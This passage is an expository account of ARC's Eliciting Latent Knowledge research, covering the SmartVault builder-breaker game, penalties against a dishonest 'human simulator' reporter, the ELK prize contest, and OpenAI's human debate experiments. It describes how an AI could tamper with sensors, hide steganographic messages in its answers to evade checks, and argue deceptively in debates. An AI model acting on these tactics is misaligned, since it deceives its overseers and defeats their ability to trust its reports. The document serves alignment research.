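ARC also wrote out an example that doesn't depend on the meaning of words like "diamond". It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many living neighbours they have. The predictor represents individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of living cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. One of these, called D, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. Suppose the reporter is asked whether there is a D at some location. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to a D and adds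 up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator keeps only the block counts and computes the probability that a person who saw them would assign to a D being there. The report gives short programs for both, so in this example at least, the difference between an honest reporter and a dishonest one is precisely defined.

### Training on questions people can answer

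The builder's simplest strategy is to train the reporter only on scenes that people understand. Engineers let a weak AI operate the vault. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can tell. People answer questions about what happened, and the engineers train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that representation may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

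The breaker's counterexample is the human simulator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the training data consist of 1,000 scenes that people understand, and that 50 later scenes contain tampering too well hidden for people to notice.

| | 1,000 training scenes | 50 scenes of hidden tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 correct | 50 correct |
| Human simulator | 1,000 correct | 0 correct |

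Training uses only the left-hand column, where the two reporters give the same answers. Adding the 50 difficult scenes to the training data would make training favor the human simulator. People would label every one of those scenes "the diamond is safe", so the human simulator would match all 1,050 labels and the direct translator would match only 1,000.

Mistakes in the labels also favour the human simulator. If people tend to misjudge a certain kind of scene and get 2 of the 1,000 wrong, a good enough simulation of them will make the same 2 mistakes, while the direct translator will lose marks for answering those 2 correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. Engineers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and train another AI to point out reasons for doubt. But even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well.

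Some bad reporters are too contrived to worry about. For example, ARC ignores a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because it expects ordinary training methods to avoid such reporters. The human simulator is a more serious rival because it answers questions the way the people who labeled the data did. Training might not produce it, but the breaker has shown that nothing in the data prevents this, and the builder has no other argument that it won't happen.

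### Letting the operator write the labels

The builder next proposes using labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the scene herself. When she succeeds, she labels the diamond as gone, although an observer would have said it was safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets some of the training questions wrong.

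ARC imagines that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who wonders about tampering happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90. He finds that nobody has used them and concludes that the camera hasn't been tampered with. The operator has an advantage because she chose her actions to have a particular effect.

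But she understands nothing that the observer couldn't, and he would follow her plan if she explained it. The breaker therefore describes a better human simulator, one that does the best inference it can within the human Bayes net. In effect, it simulates an observer patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9.

The improved human simulator does not have to do this inference perfectly to match the direct translator on the training data. No computer could do it perfectly in every case, since decoding a message the operator had encrypted, for example, could take impossibly long. When the predictor fails to detect the operator's trick, however, the direct translator gets the question wrong too. When the predictor does detect it, the human simulator should also be able to find it, because a person thought of it.

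The direct translator and the simulated observer give different answers when the vault's AI uses knowledge that is entirely missing from the human net. In ARC's example, an attack exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The direct translator would report the tampering, but even the most patient simulated observer would lack the concepts to detect it. An operator who carried out such an attack would probably have found it by chance, and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. More careful or more cunning labellers cannot solve this, so the builder has to find a way for people to learn what they do not yet know.

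### Giving people AI assistants

People add to their understanding by reading, arguing, observing and running experiments, which ARC calls "doing science". People alone would do this far too slowly to keep up with a quickly improving AI, so the builder proposes that AI assistants do much of it. An operator who has learned about the transistors from these assistants could stage the memory attack and label it correctly. The reporter that reasons within people's original Bayes net would then fail in training.

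The assistants might themselves be dangerous. One proposal for training them safely is iterated amplification. When a question is too hard for a person to answer alone, the person divides it into smaller questions and gives these to AI assistants. Engineers then train a new assistant to answer as the person and the assistants did together, and the person uses copies of the new assistant for still harder questions. If each question divides into five, an answer after three rounds depends on 5³ = 125 small questions, each simple enough for a person to check. Another proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

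Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that all this works, meaning that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to amplification and debate, and thought that the most severe ones remain even in this favourable case.

The breaker's counterexample is that teaching people everything the predictor represents might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Gradient descent produced the predictor by adjusting its numbers until it predicted well, and nobody had to understand the adjustments, whereas science improves people's understanding through steps they can follow. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins,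 with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the explaining model might well take much more computation. A strategy that needed so much extra computation would not be competitive.

Within a competitive budget, the assistants can extend people's understanding only so far. A reporter that does its best inference in this extended human net will answer every training question correctly, as far as anyone can tell. It will still fail if the vault uses something the extended net doesn't include.

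In *My research methodology*, Christiano described a similar way amplification could fail, which helps explain why the cost might be so high. An AI learns to predict videos by trying many possible models of physics and keeping a good one. This search is far more complex than anything the finished AI can do while answering a question, and the AI can't memorise all the intermediate results. So it can't break the search into small pieces for assistants to do and a person to check. Developers can refuse to use a model found this way and fall behind their competitors, or use it and risk a plan that makes the cameras show something false.

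Rohin Shah recalled an early objection of the same kind. If people know only one of two languages, it is hard to see how they could translate between them by dividing up the task. A network can learn to translate from an enormous amount of text, but none of these people could supply that knowledge by answering a small question. Christiano replied that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions.

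The builder has a possible reply to the cost argument. The counterexample would fail if someone could show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not see how to show this. The builder could keep suggesting ways for people to discover some feature of the world, and the breaker could keep answering, without contradiction, that they would not work. The breaker wins this round mainly because the builder has the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that gradient descent far outperforms science, and whether it does might vary by subject.

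### Letting people adopt the best model

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, perhaps people could use something like it to improve their own understanding of the world. This is the aim of imitative generalisation, which ARC describes as speculative. It has three parts.

- Engineers define a large set of changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
- They train a model to predict how a person, with help from AI assistants, would forecast the videos after accepting a given change.
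- They search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

Suppose one proposed change states that a certain pattern of signals corrupts the computer's memory. People who accept it will forecast some videos better than people who don't, so the search will tend to keep it without anyone having to discover the fact by experiment. If all goes well, the search finds the best net available using about the same resources as training the predictor. People then use that net to operate the vault and label the results. A reporter limited to what science could have discovered with the same resources would get some of these labels wrong.

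The builder is relying on the search to add facts about transistors without changing "diamond" and "robber". The breaker replies that the best net for predicting videos may not contain those nodes. Or it might keep the words but change what they mean, which is at least as bad because people may not notice. Either way, people would have a net that predicts the video very well, but they wouldn't know how to use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room. This is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world.

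### An impossible story and its repair

Christiano's earlier story against imitative generalisation, in which an AI simulates everything atom by atom, shows how much a builder can achieve by calling a scenario implausible. In that story, the search leaves out the statements that connect atoms to everyday things because of the penalty for improbable changes. Suppose each such statement halves a model's prior probability, which is how plausible the model seems before anyone compares it with the data. Fifty statements explaining which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond would then make the model 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times less probable without improving its forecasts.

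The builder objected that a computer cannot simulate a situation that includes itself in this much detail. It would have to keep track of every one of its own atoms using only those atoms. This is a good objection because the story contradicts something everyone accepts, so nobody needs to estimate how likely it is.

The challenge gave the builder only what Christiano calls a temporary sigh of relief, because the story did not depend on simulating atoms. It required only that the AI predict the video using concepts from which people cannot easily work out the facts they care about. Christiano's repaired story keeps this requirement and drops the impossible simulation, although he allows that more detail might reveal another inconsistency.

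The repaired story is more believable than the original but less definite. Anyone can say what a simulation of atoms contains, and could therefore find the contradiction in it, but it is much harder to find one in a story about "alien" concepts that nobody has described. A breaker who responded to every challenge by becoming vaguer would be very difficult to beat, which is why the rules also allow the builder to ask for details. The Game of Life example helps here because it shows a fully specified mismatch between cells and objects that involves no contradiction. But it is a toy world with simple laws, and it does not show how large the mismatch would be between people's concepts and those of a network trained on real videos.

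### How different an AI's concepts might be

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the ELK report, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues describe several forms a mismatch between the two could take.

An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects and fluids, or of vibrating strings where physicists use the Standard Model. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this as a useful picture but not a very likely one, and suggests that if it did happen, science would probably be unusually good at working out how the new concepts relate to the old ones. An AI could also use concepts broader than human ones, such as making long-term forecasts about society from principles that don't involve what any individual wants or believes.

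Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as broader or finer. Their evidence is that people who look inside large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, find some structures they recognise and many they don't. Christiano and colleagues think the unrecognised structures may use familiar concepts in a form that nobody has yet worked out, or may have no short explanation in human terms, in which case models may become harder to understand as they improve.

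An ontology mismatch is not necessarily hopeless. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares the problem to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens running it, along with a program that turns its output into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but people who had it could watch themselves on the video, look at what the code was doing at that moment, and match its parts to things they know. The right match might become obvious within a few years. If people could reliably recognise the right match, engineers might turn people's test for it into a way of training the reporter.

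ARC wanted a procedure that would work for any Bayes net the breaker proposed, rather than a hope that people would know the right match when they saw it, but it had none. The builder therefore still has the original problem. People have a net that predicts well and can label the scenes they understand, but a straightforward search for a reporter that fits those labels may produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data alone would not be enough, and turned to regularisers, which are penalties that make training favour one reporter over another when both fit the data.

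They did not know whether ontology mismatch made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%. A trained model might also do its own learning or planning, which would raise further difficulties.

### Does it matter that no real network is a Bayes net?

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that neither neural networks nor people consist of a single Bayes net. They expect a real predictor to use rules of thumb and correlations, to have different models for different situations, and perhaps to use methods that nobody has thought of. A critic could conclude that the failure of four training methods in an imaginary vault is weak evidence about real AI.

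Besides the rule that a counterexample need only be possible, they repeat Christiano's argument that a strategy which fails on simple models is unlikely to work on complicated ones. It is also fairly clear that an honest reporter in the Bayes net case would convert the values of one net into values of the other. It would be odd if a strategy could not produce an honest reporter there but succeeded where nobody can describe what honest reporting involves. They say they also tried several other simple test cases, and similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

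This is a good reply to a builder who only points out that real networks are complicated, without explaining how the complications would help. In the first round, for example, the human simulator matches the labels no matter how the predictor works inside, because people made the labels from what they could see.

This reply is weaker against a builder who relies on a particular fact about real networks. Suppose that networks trained on a great deal of human writing tend to form a simple internal signal for whether a statement is true, and that using this signal is easier to learn than simulating a person. Training on easy questions would then produce an honest reporter, even though the same strategy can fail in the Bayes net case, where the breaker decides what the predictor contains. Christiano has said that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have any given good property somewhere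 in it. One reliable part might be enough for a reporter that only has to say whether the diamond is in the room.

Christiano and colleagues list the possibility that the simplest strategy will just work, and that ontology mismatch will never really come up, among the reasons people have for optimism. But they object that nobody knows whether this is true, and they want a strategy that does not depend on it. The four counterexamples therefore show that each strategy needs some further fact to be true before anyone can rely on it, but not how often the strategy would fail on the networks engineers actually build.

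Messiness could also affect the size at which a strategy fails. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works for a tidy Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters. In a messy network, most of the parameters would not belong to any single model of the world, so the method might keep working up to 10¹² parameters. This changes little for ARC, which wants strategies that work at any size, but the thousandfold difference would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether the method is safe for next year's system.

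The test case simplifies people as well as AIs, and this matters most in the rounds about improving human understanding. Real people do more than add nodes to a Bayes net when they learn. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could name an important feature of human learning that the Bayes net leaves out and demand a counterexample that includes it, but they do not expect this to change the result.

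One reader of *My research methodology* had the opposite worry, that a solution might work in simple cases but fail in practice. Christiano finds this more plausible than a strategy that fails on simple models but works on complex ones. He answers that the breaker would then move on to more complicated models and the game would continue. The Bayes net case defeated all four strategies, so the breaker did not need more complicated models.

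## Penalties against the dishonest reporter, and the public contest

After the four SmartVault strategies fail, the builder keeps the data unchanged and adds a penalty that depends on a reporter's internal workings, hoping it will be higher for the human simulator than for the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues analysed five such penalties and found a counterexample to each. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for better proposals.

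### How a penalty chooses between two reporters

With a regulariser, training minimises a sum:

total(r) = L(r) + λR(r)

L(r) is the question-answering loss of reporter r, R(r) is its penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. In Christiano and colleagues' sample code, λ is 0.1. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, whatever the value of λ.

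A big enough difference in penalty would also outweigh some labelling mistakes. If the human simulator reproduces 2 mistakes in 1,000 labels, the translator's average loss is higher by 0.002. With λ at 0.1, training still favours the translator if its penalty is lower by more than 0.02. ARC wanted to know how large it could make this difference before worrying much about labelling mistakes.

To defeat a penalty, the breaker has to describe a predictor for which the human simulator pays less than the translator.

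### Complexity and computing time

The direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's calculations, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, including how each of their concepts affects the others. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of its parameters.

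The breaker replies that the simulator's length depends only on the human net, while the translator's length grows with the predictor. As an invented example, the simulator might always take a million bits to describe.

| | Small predictor | Large predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10,000 bits | 10,000,000 bits |
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Training favours | Direct translator | Human simulator |

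The builder could train a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. A simulator would still need the entire human model, while the translator would need only a few concepts. If this reduced the translator's complexity for the large predictor to 100,000 bits, training would favor the translator again, but the breaker could then describe an even larger predictor.

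In ARC's Game of Life example, the translator has to store each object's complete pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores rules for how objects behave, and these grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the translator could be the longer program. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a predictor that describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, with each change making it harder to work out how many people are in the room. They admit that this example is not very realistic and that the progression can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

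The builder next penalises computing time. A human simulator must do inference across the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up the answer. Looking it up could still be slow if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes and the answer depends on many of them. But the predictor has already done the difficult inference in its own net, and the translator can reuse the results. This advantage might grow as the predictor grows.

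The breaker answers that the training questions may not require difficult inference. For example, a question that depends on decoding an encrypted message might be too hard for both the translator and the simulator. If the simulator can match the translator's answers with a fixed amount of inference, a sufficiently large predictor again makes the translator slower than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would give the translator a large enough speed advantage.

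### Reading the predictor's calculations early

A predictor computes its values in sequence and produces the finished video last. An honest reporter should be able to answer from earlier values, such as the one that represents the diamond itself, while a human simulator needs the predicted video. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads, and also for the reporter's own computation. Without the second penalty, a reporter could avoid the first by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the computation itself.

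Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond at noon, and the screen rips at three o'clock. The translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has simulated events up to noon. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches three o'clock, because a person's answer would depend on whether they see the rip.

The breaker describes a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera at noon so that it will always show a diamond. At one o'clock, he steals the diamond only if he is certain that nobody will ever find out. By noon, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A bad reporter could search for proof that the diamond is safe and for proof that people will think so, and answer "safe" as soon as it found either, which would let it finish sooner than the honest reporter. If this shortcut ever saved computation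 on the training questions, training could produce a reporter that used it.

### Working with too many predictors

The direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes have equal values. The translator's answers would be gibberish with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

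The builder therefore penalises a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. If the translator worked with a thousand and the simulator with a billion, their penalties would be 3 and 9, using base-10 logarithms. Nobody can count all possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that would still make the reporter's answers look sensible. The penalty is larger the more the algorithm can simplify the predictor.

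The breaker adds a check to the human simulator. The new reporter contains a description of the intended predictor and gives nonsense answers when paired with any other. It works with exactly one predictor, so it receives the smallest possible penalty for working with many predictors. The builder could also penalise the complexity added by storing the description. But some very large predictors are easy to describe. In a simulation of physics, the same few laws govern every atom, and the Game of Life needs only three rules for a grid of any size. Combining the two penalties could therefore fail for a predictor of this kind.

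### Comparing answers across scenes

The builder's last penalty is for inconsistency. People might notice two scenes with almost the same actions and video, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If a reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, it is probably reporting what people can see.

Some inconsistencies appear only as statistical patterns. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of corrupting the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. An innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory, raises the chance of corruption to 49%. The predictor accounts for this, but people still think the chance is 1%. The camera then shows a diamond about 50% of the time, while people expected about 2%. The two reporters explain these scenes differently.

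| | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Share with both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | About 6% |

The translator reports both events in about 0.5% of scenes, as it should if they are unrelated. The simulator hardly ever reports both, because people regard tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations for seeing a diamond, and once they accept one, they have no reason to suspect the other. Penalising a reporter for almost never reporting both would therefore favour the translator.

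A bad reporter could first simulate people and then adjust its answers to hide the pattern. To do this, it would have to learn how people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker supposes that a smaller model could be used to find the same errors. If the human net has size N, this model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Running the smaller model a million times would then take about 2,000,000N of computation, or 1/500,000 of the predictor's size. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some other consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

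### Why a solution still seemed possible

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the central difficulty was finding any penalty that favoured the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their methods seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure it contained a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

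ARC also hoped to make use of the bad reporters. The reporter that stops early has to search for proof that the diamond is really safe as well as proof that people will think so, and the part that does the first search resembles an honest translator. If people could learn the reporter's methods through imitative generalisation, they might keep the translation and discard the shortcut. This would require better penalties that forced a typical bad reporter to rely on direct translation, and ARC thought the chance of finding them was below 50%.

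### The rules and results of the contest

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win a prize without solving ELK. A proposal qualified for $5,000 if the breaker needed a new kind of test case to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either seemed promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea. It also offered intermediate prizes for promising ideas that it already knew and for new counterexamples.

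ARC listed nine features that a test case could combine. For example, the predictor could be far larger than the human net and still have a shorter description. The human simulator could answer the training questions without difficult inference. The predictor could compute what people would believe before it computed the truth. Some kinds of tampering could leave a problem that no later action would reveal. An entrant had to propose a strategy that worked even when all nine features were present, or argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted one another.

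The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 197 proposals were submitted. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and none reached $50,000.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he sat on its board and could not accept a prize.

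### Extra sensors and new experiments

Some people had sent in ideas before the contest opened, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid four of them a total of $11,000. Christiano replied to several of these ideas in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. Most of the ideas relied on finding evidence which the AI had failed to fake.

Engineers could install sensors that the predictor never has to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. But a human simulator could work out which sensors exist, predict their readings too, and answer as people would after seeing everything. Engineers could instead ask a model what an imaginary sensor would show. But they could only train this model on real sensors, so a model good at detecting sensors might treat a description of a nonexistent one as a sign that something odd had happened to the data.

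Another proposal was to ask a second AI for an experiment that would reveal the tampering. That AI might suggest an experiment that itself tampers with the sensors, which would produce suspicious results even in a normal room. The builder could look for short experiments, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering. Christiano supposed that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to expose. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps. But exposing 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than faking the evidence from scratch would take, so the most thoroughly tampered room would look the safest.

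The builder might also recognise hidden tampering because it begins in the same way as visible tampering. But Christiano imagined an AI that first installs a device to cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Changing any one of these actions would stop the AI, so there would be no similar but visible version of the tampering.

The Alignment Research Center presented these failures only as possible and did not estimate how likely they were. It is hard to believe that an AI would make its own plan so fragile. Christiano also gave a more realistic version, in which an AI has to prepare early for chaotic events, so a change at step 17 affects what it can do at step 140.

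### Making the reporter useful to another AI

The Alignment Research Center names the people behind 29 entries in six prize-winning families. Sixteen of these entries belong to one family, which rewards a reporter for giving information that another AI can use.

This idea improves on a simpler one, which earned only honourable mentions. In the simpler version, engineers could reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or a perfect fake. But a bad reporter could vary its answers without conveying what had happened, by using the predictor's internal values as random numbers to pick among stories that people would find believable.

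Random stories should do little to help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal values. The breaker responds with steganography, hiding a message inside something innocent. The reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions could encode 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages.

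The builder can remove differences in wording and require all the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then has the reporter choose a complete and consistent story about things the cameras don't show, which might include invented events on the far side of the moon, and use the choice of story as the code. If the builder excludes irrelevant questions, the reporter can still use the question of whether anyone has tampered with the camera, since people are unsure of the answer. ARC was not certain that a reporter could do this efficiently, and it gave these proposals prizes because the breaker had to make an extra pessimistic assumption to defeat them.

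The other main families were as follows.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that would help another AI to predict people | Training could find a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task |
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's internal values | Working out what people will believe may take fewer values than working out the truth |
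| Compress the predictor's state to what the reporter needs | The compressor could simulate people and store the answers they would give |
| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then check its other answers | A bad reporter could read a tiny change as a coded instruction and simulate what people would expect to follow |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may add an entirely new way of forecasting, for which a human simulator is simpler than a translator |
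| Let the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons as people do | The predictor could describe an imaginary computer running the calculation it needs, and the helper would do the calculation |

According to ARC, many machine-learning researchers hope that an AI that is honest early in training will stay honest, because each update is small and becoming dishonest would take a larger one. Training a series of reporters relies on a similar hope. To counter it, the breaker needs only one point in training where staying honest takes a larger update than becoming dishonest.

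Several of these counterexamples depend on the premise that a human simulator is much simpler or faster than a direct translator. ARC usually states this openly. If the premise is false for the networks that engineers actually build, many of the rejected proposals might work.

### A round over continuity

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award of the first round. ARC credits him alone with the proposal that a reporter should be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only a little when the world changes a little.

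In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The screen takes 1 second to go up on his first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. By the tenth it takes 1/512 of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts, then answers that the diamond is safe on the tenth. A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favour the translator.

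To apply this penalty, engineers need a way to tell when the world has changed only a little. The obvious method is to compare the predictor's internal values. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the honest answers would change sharply while the internal values hardly moved.

The builder could require the predictor to use a smoother representation, in which small internal changes lead to small changes in what the camera shows or what happens next. The breaker answers that the world is not always smooth. A ball with slightly more momentum might go over the top of a hill instead of rolling back, and be somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center knew of no definition of continuity that both avoided these problems and made the translator smoother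 than the simulator.

The predictor that reasons in sentences is a counterexample to the simplest form of the proposal. ARC's case against the more refined forms is weaker, because it amounts to saying that nobody had yet found a suitable definition.

### Whether outsiders could play

The awards suggest that people outside ARC could learn the builder–breaker game. Of the 197 proposals, 56 (about 28%) earned a prize or an honourable mention, and their number and quality surprised ARC. In a later review under ARC's announcement of the report, one entrant wrote that most of the value had come from seeing the method in action. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest existed mostly to find people whom ARC, then just Christiano and Mark Xu, might hire.

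Outsiders could also propose strategies in conversation. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) announcement, one reader suggested comparing a machine's state with states people understand, according to what each implies about future observations, and issuing a warning whenever the machine was far from all of them. ARC replied with the counterexample of a machine that has connected its camera to a box that simulates what people expect to see. Its distance from a normal state would be zero, so there would be no warning.

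The reader accepted this but argued that such a machine might no longer know that anything was wrong, in which case it would not be a counterexample under ARC's own rules. ARC answered that the machine had planned the tampering and so must have known about it. ARC doubted that this kind of proposal could work in the worst case, but was "not at all confident". The two players had quickly found where they disagreed, but the rules did not settle the question.

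Not all the entrants were outsiders, however. ARC's report thanks both Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, another of the credited entrants, for helpful discussions.

At a high level, most submissions explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered, and ARC writes that it underestimated how much they would converge. This convergence is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy solution. But the entrants had all been directed to the same report, with its two reporters, five penalties and list of counterexamples. People who start from the same description of a problem are likely to come up with similar answers and may overlook the same things.

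### ARC as both breaker and judge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose the counterexamples, decided whether a proposal required a new one, and awarded the money. It had to decide, for instance, whether a counterexample with the same structure as an old one counted as new. ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was sure it had made mistakes but did not plan to correct them.

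ARC had good reason to judge fairly, since it wanted a solution and was looking for people to hire. It also published its counterexamples, so anyone can check whether a bad reporter would satisfy a given penalty. A counterexample's plausibility is much harder to check, and there was nobody to appeal to if ARC misjudged it. An independent judge might have decided that hiding messages in consistent stories was too far-fetched, or that it was too obvious to deserve a prize.

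The rules allowed entrants to challenge the assumptions of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by arguing that the nine features could not occur together. But the families of proposals described in ARC's results cover about 90% of the submissions, and all of them are training strategies. Almost all entrants accepted the breaker's description of the world and tried to design a strategy that would work in it.

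## Debate between AIs: a failure found by experiment

ARC rejected the ELK proposals by argument alone. Debate, a training method in which two AIs argue before a human judge, failed in experiments where people took the place of the AIs. Some of its supporters later proved a theorem in response.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. The AIs take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

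*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large program while a second AI looks for faults in it. The second AI claims one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that relies on a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

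The honest debater should win such a contest because an argument for a false conclusion contains at least one false step, which the honest debater can point out. If the argument has a million steps, the debaters can narrow their dispute to a single step by halving the disputed part 20 times. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may require debaters with unlimited computing power.

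### Trying it on people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with human experts in place of the AIs. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reasoned in *Writeup* that if a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to be lazy and wrong. Rules that made human experts answer honestly might also make an AI answer honestly.

One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse answer by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team later accepted only judges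 who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

When the debates failed, the team described the problem as precisely as they could, wrote a rule to prevent it, and started again. They planned to try harder questions and offer bounties for breaking the rules if the debates began to work reliably. This process resembles the builder–breaker method, except that the breaker had to make a trick work on a real judge.

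At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the dishonest one could often avoid giving a clear answer. One dishonest debater, asked whether uneven freezing would change the water level, pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team therefore introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

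Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, its "displacement" increases, so water spills over. Displacement increases for the ice alone but not for the ice and air together, and the debater could switch between these meanings depending on which claim was attacked. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so the team approximated this by returning to the earlier point in the debate. It also suggested asking a teammate who had seen only the debate up to then.

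Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a report from December 2020, list several further tricks and remedies.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Make claims that are each true but misleading together | Debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of the score |
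| Exaggerate how certain a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
| Make two claims, one of which must be false, when the opponent cannot tell which | The opponent's probability for the second claim can assume that the first is true |

The rule about exaggeration shows how much the scoring can matter. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, she gains about 0.02 over her opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

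### An error that neither debater can find

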